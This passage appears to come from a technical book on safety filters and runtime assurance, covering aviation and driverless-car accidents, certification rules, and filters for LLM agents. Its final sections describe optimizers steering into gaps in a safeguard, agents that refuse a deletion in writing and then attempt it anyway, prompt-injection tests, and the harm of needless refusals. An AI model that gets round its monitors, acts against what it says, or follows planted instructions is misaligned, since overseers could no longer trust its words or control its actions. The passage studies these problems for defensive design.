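MCAS therefore had no envelope and no monitor that checked whether the pilot's command was safe. It moved the stabilizer whenever one sensor indicated a high angle of attack during manual flight with the flaps up. Unlike the Airbus pilots, a 737 crew could counter the movement with a switch or cut power to the motor. But the stabilizer stays where the motor leaves it, so the effect of a wrong MCAS command continued after the command ended.

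Before the Lion Air crash of 29 October 2018, mechanics fitted a replacement sensor that read 21° too high. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. Each time, the captain trimmed it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened 21 times in little more than five minutes. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed back too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

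The FAA identified three faults in MCAS. It relied on one sensor. It reset itself whenever the pilot released the trim switch and could act again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount regardless of its current position, so several in a row could leave the crew unable to hold the nose up with the column.

The remaining safeguard was the crew. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. But SCSC, the Safety-Critical Systems Club, reports that in 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and found the result catastrophic. Lion Air's pilots had never heard of MCAS, because the flight manuals and training left it out. The alert that warned pilots when the two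 sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge.

A crew could recover from this fault. The pilots who flew the same Lion Air jet the evening before the crash did so by switching off the stabilizer motor. After the crash, the FAA ordered all crews to use this procedure, but the Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later. The FAA then required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the crew acts.

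Indonesia's investigators blamed training and maintenance as well as the design, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) counts nine contributing factors in their report. Still, a single bad sensor should not have been able to start the sequence.

### Fallbacks on the road

A driverless car's usual fallback is to stop, preferably at the side of the road. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

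In its recall notice to the US road safety regulator, Cruise said that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. After a side impact, moving out of traffic is often sensible. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a side camera had briefly captured the woman's legs, but the software didn't track her as a person. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay stopped after this kind of crash.

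In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's fallback came too late. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

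The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had made the car wait one second before braking hard. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash after that, the car would only slow gently and alert its human operator. The engineers had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The operator had been looking at a phone, and the board named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor.

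A rough calculation shows what a second was worth. Take a car moving at 18 metres per second, or 65 kilometres an hour, which can brake at 7 metres per second squared. With 1.2 seconds to go, it is 21.6 metres away. If the brakes act instantly, its speed at impact is

$$\sqrt{18^2 - 2\times 7\times 21.6} \approx 4.6 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 17 kilometres an hour. If it waits a second and then brakes just as hard, it hits at about 60. Uber dropped the delay after the crash.

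The F-16's ground-collision system also prioritizes not interfering with the pilot over preventing a crash, but its designers had worked out how late a pull-up could safely start. Uber's system already recognized danger late, and its delay used up most of the remaining time. The rest was left to a person who had little to do but watch.

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. By the company's count, its cars got through more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car, but a fleet that stops during a blackout can block a road that fire engines need. Testing a single car would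 not reveal this problem.

### Four ways a specification can fall short

A proof covers only the limits and faults that engineers list, so it can't reveal hazards they left out. Airbus engineers had listed false angle-of-attack readings but not spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and Cruise's fallback made no provision for a person under the car.

Other hazards are on the list, but nobody can measure them. Angle of attack is among the most important quantities in flight, and the Lufthansa computers no longer had a correct value for it, with no sign of the error. Better logic helps only if another reading contains the missing information.

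In some states no action is safe. Neither the Cruise taxi nor the Uber car could brake in time once it recognized the danger, and other road users can always force a car out of its envelope. Invariance proofs don't cover what to do in these states. They count impacts at 17 and 60 kilometres an hour equally as breaches, although the difference in speed may decide whether someone lives. A filter needs a separate rule for limiting harm when it can't prevent it. Uber's rule for that situation was to brake gently.

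Finally, limits can conflict, as they did for the robot carrying coffee past a glass. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 40 metres ahead, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it can just stop in time. A second car follows 10 metres behind at the same speed, with the same brakes and a driver who takes a second to react. The second car needs 60 metres to stop, so it will stop 50 metres beyond the first car's current position. The first car must travel at least 50 metres to avoid being hit from behind, but it would hit the obstacle after 40.

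With only the obstacle or only the follower, the car would be safe. If Env(A) is the largest envelope for limit A, then

$$\text{Env}(A \text{ and } B)\ \subseteq\ \text{Env}(A)\cap \text{Env}(B)$$

and the joint envelope can be much smaller than the overlap. Engineers who prove two filters separately and then install both have not proved that the pair is safe.

### Why an optimizer makes a gap worse

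The pattern that the Qantas computers mishandled occurred by chance, once in 28 million hours. A controller trained to maximize a reward might reach a gap in its rules far more often.

Suppose a filter permits 1,000 actions in some state, and one of them is dangerous. A controller that chooses at random takes that action once in 1,000 times, but one that always picks the highest-scoring action takes it every time if it scores best and never otherwise. Dangerous actions often score well. People write limits mainly against things that would otherwise be tempting, such as driving fast or cutting corners, and the actions that a badly drawn limit narrowly misses are usually tempting for the same reason.

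For example, a warehouse robot might be required to stay a metre away from any person it detects, and rewarded for faster deliveries. If its sensors miss people who crouch behind low shelves, aisles with low shelves will look clear even when someone is there, and the robot won't detour around them. Training will then favour routes through those aisles because they are faster, even if the robot has no intention of evading the rule.

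Prediction errors have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues note that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model's clearance estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one metre. A planner compares several equally good actions and picks the one with the largest predicted clearance.

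| Actions compared | Average overestimate for the chosen action | Chance that a 2-metre margin covers the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 98% |
| 10 | 1.5 m | 79% |
| 100 | 2.5 m | 10% |

An engineer who tested the model on randomly chosen actions would find no bias and might think a two-metre margin generous. A filter that relied on the same model would repeat the planner's mistakes. A filter with its own sensors and model would catch many of them, and so would a filter that certifies the whole set of permitted actions before the planner proposes one.

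The argument has limits. If the reward already heavily penalizes the harm, and training includes situations where it happens, the optimizer will learn to avoid it even where the filter does not intervene. The optimizer may also never find a very narrow gap during training. No accident described here tests the argument, because none of the controllers was searching for a way around its safeguard. The closest evidence comes from simulation, where agents trained to dock a spacecraft kept proposing actions that would break the speed limits and relied on the filter to stop them.

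The F-16 filter with no limit on speed had a gap of this kind. The test pilot had no reason to exploit it, but a learned agent might if flying slowly helped it stay behind an opponent.

### Remedies and their costs

The revised MCAS compares two sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5°, because comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. A 737 can fly without MCAS, but a filter that is the only protection against an unverified controller can't simply switch itself off. It would have to trigger a backup that needs neither sensor.

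Three sensors can outvote a faulty one, and Airbus redesigned its algorithm so that, according to the ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), bad data from any single unit no longer affects it. That would not have helped the Lufthansa crew. If each sensor fails on one flight in 10,000, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two of three fail on the same flight is

$$3q^2 = 3\times(10^{-4})^2 = 3\times10^{-8}$$

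If one failure in 20 has a shared cause such as ice, the chance is at least 5 in a million, more than 150 times higher. Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to fail together. The ATSB mentions checking the angle of attack against the aircraft's pitch, which is measured by gyroscopes rather than vanes in the airflow. Designers still have to decide what the system should do when the two kinds of sensor disagree.

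Better hazard analysis can find more of the hazards missing from the list, though no method can show that such a list is complete. The usual method starts from known component failures and works out their effects, which is why everyone missed the repeated spikes. The ATSB recommends also starting from the design itself and trying different input values for safety-critical functions in each mode of operation, especially during changes between modes. This would probably have exposed the 1.2-second gap. Doing it for a whole aircraft is laborious, and the automated tools of the time would probably not have helped, because they too started from known failures. The investigators also found little research on how safety analysts work or how to help them make fewer mistakes.

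Limiting an override's authority reduces the harm when it acts by mistake. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and stops while the pilots still have enough control to manoeuvre. Similar limits helped on the Qantas flight. One of the two mechanisms that pushed the nose down works only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up, and the other requires two seconds of confirmation below 500 feet. In simulated dives just above that height, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet.

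But a weaker override is also less able to recover from danger, so it has to intervene earlier. Another option with human pilots is to let them overrule the protections. Boeing's 777 lets the crew do this by using enough force, on the theory that a person may have information the computer lacks. A learned controller with that power would no longer be constrained by the filter, so the power would have to go to a person or to another trusted system with its own sensors.

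Graded fallbacks offer more choices than a full stop, such as slowing down, staying put, pulling over or asking for help, but choosing among them is difficult. Cruise's software had more than one response and chose the wrong one because it misclassified the crash. Each extra option adds a diagnosis that can be wrong, and the system has to make it just after something unexpected has happened.

A car that asks for help also needs someone free to answer. If 1,000 cars each ask once an hour and each answer takes a minute, about 17 people are busy at any time. If a blackout makes every car ask every five minutes, the fleet needs 200 people. An operator can keep more staff ready or call cars in before a queue builds up, but both cost money even on days when nothing happens. An evaluator should therefore ask about the fallback for the whole fleet as well as for one car.

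### What carries over to learned controllers

None of these systems paired a learned optimizer with a proved envelope, so an advocate of runtime assurance could argue that the accidents are weak evidence about the design. That argument has some merit for Qantas 72. Anyone trying to prove that data from one unit can never push the nose down would have had to consider every sequence of readings, including two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and the proof would have failed there. The ATSB doubts that merely writing down such a requirement would have led to more testing, but a proof is more demanding than testing because it must cover every case.

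A proof would have helped much less in the other accidents. The Lufthansa protection could have been proved safe with one faulty sensor, but two failed. A proof that MCAS was safe if pilots responded within three seconds might have been valid, but the pilots would still have taken longer. Cruise could have proved that its cars, while pulling over, never hit an obstacle they had detected. In each case, the proof would have rested on a false assumption, and replacing the pilot or the driving software with a neural network would not have made that assumption true.

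A network would avoid some of the human difficulties, such as losing time searching a checklist while alarms sound. But it might respond badly to an override that was absent from its training, and it could not suspect the sensors, ask for advice and switch off the safeguard, as the Lufthansa crew did.

Learned controllers would also make accidents harder to investigate. The Australian investigators could explain the Qantas dive because the computers followed a written rule, and Airbus could reproduce the elevator movements by running that rule in simulation. If a safety filter also followed a written rule, investigators could reconstruct where its protection failed in the same way. It would be much harder to explain why a learned controller had steered towards that gap in the protection, and without an explanation nobody could be confident that patching the rule would not lead the controller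 to another gap.

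## What certification authorities ask for

The Australian investigators could trace the Qantas dive to a written rule partly because aviation authorities require developers to document their software in detail. Authorities judge airborne software mainly by how its developers specified, built and checked it, and they don't ask for a measured failure rate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains that a conventional safety assessment treats only hardware as failing at random and puts no figure on the reliability of software. Testing could never establish the reliability figures that aviation needs, so authorities have to rely on evidence of careful development instead.

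### Assurance levels

Engineers first list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and the worst effect of each failure. That effect determines the software's assurance level, which in turn determines how many objectives the developers must meet under DO-178C, the software standard that EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both accept.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
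|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of code |

Developers write requirements, write code to meet them, and record which requirement each piece of code serves. They test the program against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, the tests may be incomplete, a requirement may be missing, or the program may be able to do something nobody asked for.

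Neural networks fit this process badly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing. As with the pendulum network, none of the weights traces to a written requirement, because the required behaviour is implicit in the training data. The network that flies may differ slightly from the one developers trained, because it has to run on a much smaller computer.

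EASA asks for "learning assurance", which shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. Applicants must show that their data represent the conditions in which the system will operate. They must also test the network on separate data, bound how much worse it will perform on new inputs than on its training data, and show that it stays stable under small disturbances.

Runtime assurance offers a different solution, which is to leave the network unassured and certify the parts around it.

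### ASTM F3269

ASTM, a private standards organization, sets out how to use runtime assurance in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269. This edition, which is current, presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time. ASTM wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft but suggests that it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft.

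The primary controller is a "complex function" in ASTM's vocabulary. Around it, the designer has to place four kinds of trusted component:

- An input manager checks incoming data for consistency and passes on only data that the other trusted components can rely on.
- A safety monitor continuously evaluates the aircraft, the complex function or both, and chooses which controller should act.
- A switch connects the controller that the monitor has chosen.
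- One or more recovery functions, the backup controllers, keep the aircraft in a safe state.

Developers must assure all four to the level that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. If a wrong command from the network could destroy the aircraft, the filter may need level A evidence even though the network does not.

ASTM requires designers to set the limits in advance and counts any breach as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system. By that definition, the slight load-factor overshoots in the Guardrails flights were failures. The monitor therefore has to act before a limit is reached, at a threshold the designers calculate from the limits. The system covers only situations that the monitor can detect and a recovery function can handle. For example, a monitor that detects ice adds no coverage if every recovery function needs ice-free wings.

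The trusted components are also not allowed to use unassured data directly. This would rule out many of the robot-arm filters described earlier, which locate the obstacle with learned vision software, unless an input manager could check that location against more trustworthy data.

In return, developers can use components with no aviation paperwork, such as automotive parts or programs whose source code is unavailable. They can also upgrade the complex function after certification with less need to revise the approval. The 2017 edition advised keeping needless interventions to a minimum because they undermine users' confidence. It also suggested that repeated takeovers in one mission might mean the complex function was not working properly.

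Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have publicly accepted F3269 as a general means of compliance, which is an approved way of showing that a design meets the regulations. According to its 2017 edition, F3269 was expected to become one, but in 2021 ASTM only "anticipated" that the practice would help authorities accept the functions it covers. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including an FAA employee, have explained the reasoning behind the revision, but helping to write a standard doesn't commit an authority to accepting it. An applicant can still propose F3269 for a particular aircraft and try to persuade the authority to accept it.

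### EASA

In March 2024, EASA published a concept paper setting out its expectations for machine learning in systems that assist a person (Level 1) or share tasks with one (Level 2). It isn't binding, but EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

EASA gives applicants some credit for a monitor and backup. It concedes that nobody may be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective. An applicant who has only partly met the learning-assurance and explainability objectives may therefore add a monitor that shuts off the learned system and recovers with a "traditional backup system". This can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment or in the security and ethics reviews. EASA doesn't say how much missing evidence an effective monitor and backup can offset, so the applicant has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

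Authorities may also require the filter in addition to evidence about the network, rather than as a substitute for it. EASA is more likely to expect a filter when the function is more critical and the learned system has more authority, which is also when it expects the most evidence about the network.

For now, EASA will not accept level A or B components inside the learned part, or any lowering of assurance levels within it. ARP4754, the usual guideline for aircraft systems, does let designers lower levels through redundancy. If a catastrophe can happen only when two independent components both fail, developers can build one to level A and the other to level C. A level A filter might therefore allow a level C network, which is within EASA's limit. EASA's wording doesn't make clear whether this is allowed. Bezzecchi and colleagues read it strictly, and say that applicants get no reduction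 just because the network is one component of a larger system. Even if EASA does allow it, developers would have to produce the full evidence for level C, which is far more than F3269 requires for a complex function.

A filter doesn't remove the need for explanations. EASA wants developers and investigators to be able to understand how the system reached a result, and users to get explanations suited to their task. At Level 2, the user must also be able to intervene in every decision or action.

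In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal limits how critical an AI system can be and forbids safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

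A new draft of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in June, is more relevant to the controllers discussed here. It adds reinforcement learning, the method used to train most of them, and Level 3 systems, which act with little or no human supervision. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the draft's opening chapters, describes an independent "operational oversight system" that would take the place of a human supervisor at Level 3, which sounds close to a safety filter. According to the summary, applicants could also have the assurance level reduced by one if they showed that the AI makes operations safer overall, but having a monitor would not be enough.

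### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA has published less general guidance and prefers to learn from individual projects. It uses a document called an issue paper to agree with each applicant on a method of compliance. Its 2024 roadmap recommends starting with functions that can do little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe no general rule that would let an applicant provide less evidence about a network because a monitor supervises it. In the roadmap, the FAA expects applicants to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements and that people can understand or oversee those decisions. Accepting oversight in place of understanding might allow an opaque controller inside a filter, though the demand for traceability makes this less likely.

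The best-documented FAA case is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is only at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the network still had to meet all of that level's requirements. Collins had to document the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results before the FAA agreed on the method of compliance. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own account.

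SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards in the United States and Europe, are preparing a joint standard on machine learning. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only networks trained by supervised learning before they enter service, and only where the safety assessment calls for level C or lower. It doesn't describe any reduction in the evidence required for a network with a monitor and backup. The first issue leaves out human factors, so it won't specify what a crew needs to understand. The committee has left reinforcement learning for the second issue.

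The committee planned to publish in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also has reservations about the document's emphasis on the development process. The FAA would prefer evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error, sensitivity to small input changes, and behaviour on inputs outside the intended conditions.

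No civil aircraft product appears to have been approved on the argument that a certified filter makes an unassured learned controller acceptable. The Collins network only gives advice, which the pilot checks. Auto GCAS is a filter in daily service, but it is military and its primary controller is a pilot.

### When one channel may be perfect

An authority that wanted to give more credit for a filter would need a way to combine evidence about the filter with evidence about the network. Multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose each fails on one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion when the system must act correctly to stay safe. If the failures were independent, both would fail on one demand in a million. But if all the failures fall within the hardest 1% of demands, each component fails on one in ten of those. Even if the failures are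 independent within that 1%, both components fail on one demand in 10,000 overall, 100 times as often.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way around this in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems…*. They pair a complex channel, A, with a channel, B, that is simple enough that it could be perfect, meaning that it would never fail in service. Nobody can be certain that B is perfect, so an assessor estimates p_B, the probability that it isn't. The probability that A fails on a random demand is p_A.

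The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. A perfect B never fails, so a joint failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B$$

If A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is

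$$10^{-4}\times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$$

or one joint failure in 10 million demands. If a demand arises once in every 100 flight hours, that is one in a billion per hour, the figure that civil aviation requires for catastrophic failures.

The multiplication is valid because B either has a flaw or doesn't, and this is settled before any demand arrives. If we already know p_A, learning that B has a flaw doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. The hard demands that invalidated the earlier calculation therefore don't invalidate this one.

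This independence holds only if p_A and p_B are known. In practice they are estimates, and the same mistake can make both too low. If both teams worked from a requirement that left out a hazard, A is probably less reliable than it looks and B is probably flawed too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that the channels share such a problem, and assuming that both then fail every time:

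$$P(\text{both fail}) \le C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B$$

Here p_A and p_B are the assessor's estimates for the case with no shared problem, and they must be independent of each other. If C is only one in a million, the total becomes 1.1 in a million, which is 11 times the original bound. Separate sensors and a separate hazard analysis would reduce this total more than further work on proving the filter correct, which would hardly change it.

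### Applying the argument to a learned controller

The main difficulty is estimating p_A. For a network that has learned to rely on its filter, like some of the simulated docking agents, p_A could be close to 1, and the bound would be no better than p_B, which is 1 in 1,000. Assessors therefore need to test the network without its filter. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands, they need about 30,000 demands without a failure. This is feasible in a simulator if the simulated demands are realistic.

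Training can also link the two estimates. An optimizer may learn to exploit a gap in the filter, so a flawed filter tends to come with a worse network. An assessor who treated the estimates as independent would therefore be too optimistic.

Retraining changes p_A but not p_B. This conflicts with one of the main attractions of F3269, that developers can upgrade the complex function without recertifying the system. They can do so freely if the safety case makes no claim about the network, but then it must assume p_A is 1, and the filter must provide all of the safety. If the safety case relies on p_A, each new version of the network needs its own 30,000 demands.

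A p_B of 1 in 1,000 means roughly that if engineers built 1,000 filters with equally good evidence behind them, one would have a flaw. This number is a judgement, and DO-178C doesn't produce one. Littlewood and Rushby think a claim of perfection is plausible only for an extremely simple channel that engineers have analysed exhaustively. A filter with a learned envelope and a known error rate is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the filter doesn't improve the bound. Hardware and sensor failures need a separate calculation.

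Needless interventions require a different sum. A reliable network can make up for a filter that misses a danger, but it can't stop a faulty filter from overriding a good command. The rate is therefore

$$\text{needless interventions per hour} \le q \times f$$

where q is the probability that the monitor has a flaw of this kind and f is how often it would intervene needlessly if it did. If q is 1 in 1,000 and f is once in 100 hours, the bound is one needless intervention in 100,000 hours. The earlier example allowed one missed rescue in a billion hours, so needless interventions could be 10,000 times as common. Littlewood and Rushby weight each rate by the harm it does and add the results. In this example, the needless interventions would do more harm in total unless each was less than one ten-thousandth as bad as a missed rescue. A brief, gentle turn easily meets that condition, but a sudden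 dive that throws passengers against the ceiling may not.

The sum counts only interventions caused by flaws, and leaves out the probably far more frequent ones that come from an overcautious envelope.

### Whether bounded behaviour is enough

The argument for bounding a learned controller is that safety depends on which states the aircraft can reach, and a good filter controls those states whatever the network does. Slagel and colleagues at NASA base their black-box proofs on this view.

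EASA accepts similar reasoning for software tools. In a paper for a meeting of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. But a safety filter checks less than this, because it lets through bad commands if the aircraft can recover from them.

Other traffic may not need an exact prediction of what a machine will do. In one of Slagel and colleagues' examples, a drone follows a leader whose speed stays between a known minimum and maximum, and the proof needs no other information about the leader's plans. Suppose the follower is flying at 20 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and checks the distance once a second. It needs a gap of 120 metres to avoid reaching a leader that might stop at any moment, but only 35 metres if the leader never flies slower than 10 metres per second.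 The leader could be controlled by an opaque neural network, as long as its speed stayed within the known limits.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use in aviation. It wants humans to remain the only decision-makers, with full oversight. This is partly a view about who should be in charge, which engineering can't settle. There is also a practical argument that a crew can't supervise a system properly if they don't know what it normally does. If the aircraft turns unexpectedly, they have seconds to decide whether the system has made an error or is responding to something they missed. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

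This argument is strongest when a person is the backup controller, as F3269 allows. The safety case then has to include the time the pilot needs to recognize a problem, and unforeseeable behaviour makes that time longer and harder to estimate. Such an estimate can be badly wrong, as Boeing's was for MCAS. With an automatic backup, the crew's confusion doesn't invalidate the proof, but a confused crew may still switch off a working system.

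Wide limits on an aircraft's movement also require a lot of airspace. An aircraft that flies at 100 metres per second and can turn freely could be anywhere within 6 kilometres of where it is now a minute later, an area of about 113 square kilometres. If it must stay within 200 metres of a straight path and within 5% of its speed, the area is about 0.24 square kilometres. Air traffic control therefore has to keep other traffic out of an area about 470 times larger for the aircraft that turns freely. This may be acceptable over an empty test range, but not near a busy airport.

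For other traffic, the disagreement is largely about how tight the limits are. Designers could turn much of what other pilots need to anticipate into limits that the filter enforces, such as a maximum turn rate. They could also make the network announce its path 30 seconds ahead and have the filter hold it to that path unless safety required a change. This would sacrifice some performance, because the network would be slower to take advantage of a gap in the traffic or a change in the wind. The announcement would tell the crew where the aircraft was going but not why, so it would not satisfy the European Cockpit Association, which wants the system's decisions to be open to scrutiny.

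## Applying the design to general agents

A few numbers describe an aircraft's position and speed, and the people who have to approve it agree on what those numbers mean. The equivalent is much less clear for an agent built on a large language model, which might browse websites, buy goods, or write and run programs for its user. In a loop, the model reads text about its situation, issues a tool call, such as an instruction to place an order or delete a file, and reads the result. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, find the Simplex architecture especially relevant to supervising these agents, but say that how to adapt such methods to them is an open question.

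### Finding the parts of a filter

The table shows roughly what each part of the design would be for three kinds of work.

| Part | Browsing | Buying | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Open pages, logged-in accounts, data already read | Balance, cart, unpaid orders | Files, running programs, passwords within reach |
| Model of consequences | What each website does with a click or a form | Mostly arithmetic | What the code does when it runs |
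| Failure set | Private data reaches an outsider | Balance falls below the limit | Lost data or a leaked password |
| Backup action | Close the page | Empty the cart or cancel the order | Restore a saved copy |
| Time to react | Until the agent submits the form | Until checkout | Until the command runs |

The state has to include the agent's history. Reading a password file or sending a web request may be harmless alone, but a request sent after reading the file may contain the password. The agent's account of its state is also unreliable. In one test, Yu and colleagues told agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Some refused in writing, calling the request unethical, then read the database several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. These were older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and there were only four tasks, but the example is a good reason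 for a filter to check tool calls and ignore what the agent writes about its intentions.

The model of consequences is easy to write for a purchase but hard to write for most other actions. A developer can first run a program on a copy of the computer to see what the program does, but the copy won't show how a supplier's server or a human reader will respond.

Many backup actions can't undo what the agent has already done. Closing a web page doesn't retrieve submitted data, and restoring files doesn't unsend an email. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a filter for coding agents that sometimes proposes a safer command instead of just blocking the dangerous one. For example, if the agent tries to let every user of a computer change a file, the filter suggests letting only the owner change it. If the filter breaks down, it refers the action to a person. It gave the expected verdict in 95%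 of 300 scenarios that Yang wrote, which is useful for catching accidents but far below the reliability that a proof is meant to establish.

A software agent's filter usually has more time to decide than a car's. A car keeps moving while its filter calculates, but a file stays where it is until someone deletes it, so the agent's filter can take as long as it needs unless the task has a time limit, as auctions and payments do. But the agent's filter may get no warning of danger. A braking car approaches its limit gradually, so its filter can leave the primary controller alone until the safety margin is small. An agent can go from complete safety to disaster with one command, so its filter has to judge every irreversible action before it happens.

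### A spending limit and a duty not to mislead

A spending limit fits the theory well. Let B be the balance, c the cost of orders that the shop hasn't yet charged, and L the lowest balance the user will accept. The margin is

$$h = B - c - L$$

With £500 in the account, £250 of uncharged orders and a lower limit of £100, the margin is £150. The filter allows any purchase up to that amount. The backup is to buy nothing, which keeps the margin unchanged as long as nothing else draws on the account.

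Subscriptions make the problem more like the braking car. Suppose the agent has signed up for a service at £30 a month, and cancellation takes effect only after two more payments. The account needs at least £160 when the agent cancels. A balance of £120 does not break the limit yet, but it is outside the envelope.

Several agents sharing a budget create another problem. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of a system with $100,000 in which one agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Either purchase fits the budget, but if both agents buy at once, they overspend by $5,000. Sterling therefore lets agents only propose changes. A single program with access to the whole budget accepts or rejects the proposals one at a time, and Sterling proves that it preserves the stated limits whatever the agents propose. The program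 will also enforce a limit that someone has stated badly.

The rule "Do not mislead the customer" has no such margin, because there is no agreed measure of how close a sentence comes to being misleading. Suppose a customer asks whether a washing machine is reliable, and the agent replies that most buyers rate it highly. That may be true and still mislead if the motors tend to fail a year after people leave their ratings. Whether the customer is misled depends on what they already know and what they infer, which no sensor measures. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that engineers can measure how far a signal is from breaking a rule but have no comparable measure for meaning.

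General agents also lack a backup action that is safe in every case. An agent that is short of money can stop buying, but if it stops talking when a customer asks about a known fault, its silence may mislead the customer.

Developers can enforce parts of the duty. A filter can check that any price the agent quotes matches the price in the shop's database, or require the agent to copy the refund policy word for word. Developers could also train a classifier to score replies for honesty, but the boundary would then be a statistical estimate, as it was for the robot carrying coffee. An agent that earns its reward from sales might still learn to mislead in ways that the rules and the classifier miss.

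### When refusing or stopping does harm

Most filters for language models respond to danger by refusing. This is reasonable when the danger is in the text, such as instructions for making a bomb, because text that is never written can't harm anyone. Refusing works less well once an agent has started changing things. If an agent stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases, some records may end up in neither. An agent that manages a household's bills can cause a missed payment by doing nothing.

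In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) present a filter of the same name and report experiments that show the drawback of stopping. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and a benchmark in which attackers try to divert agents from their tasks, for instance by planting instructions in text that the agent reads. The researchers compared five responses to an action that broke a rule.

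| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Name the broken rule and block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

Without any attacks or filter, the agent completed 61.7% of tasks. The last response therefore did not measurably reduce task completion. Blocking provided the safety, and the explanation let the agent find another way to finish. The original Simplex design gives the primary controller no such explanation.

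A filter that can only refuse to act can also look safer than it is. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, tested one on a simulated car. It had the lowest failure rate of the filters they compared, but only because the simulation ended as soon as the filter refused to act, whereas a real car would have kept rolling towards the obstacle.

### ReGuard

Pandya and colleagues built their filter, ReGuard, to detect danger and recover from it. It is closer than most agent filters to the designs in the earlier sections because it estimates whether the agent can still reach safety and has a backup that tries to get it there.

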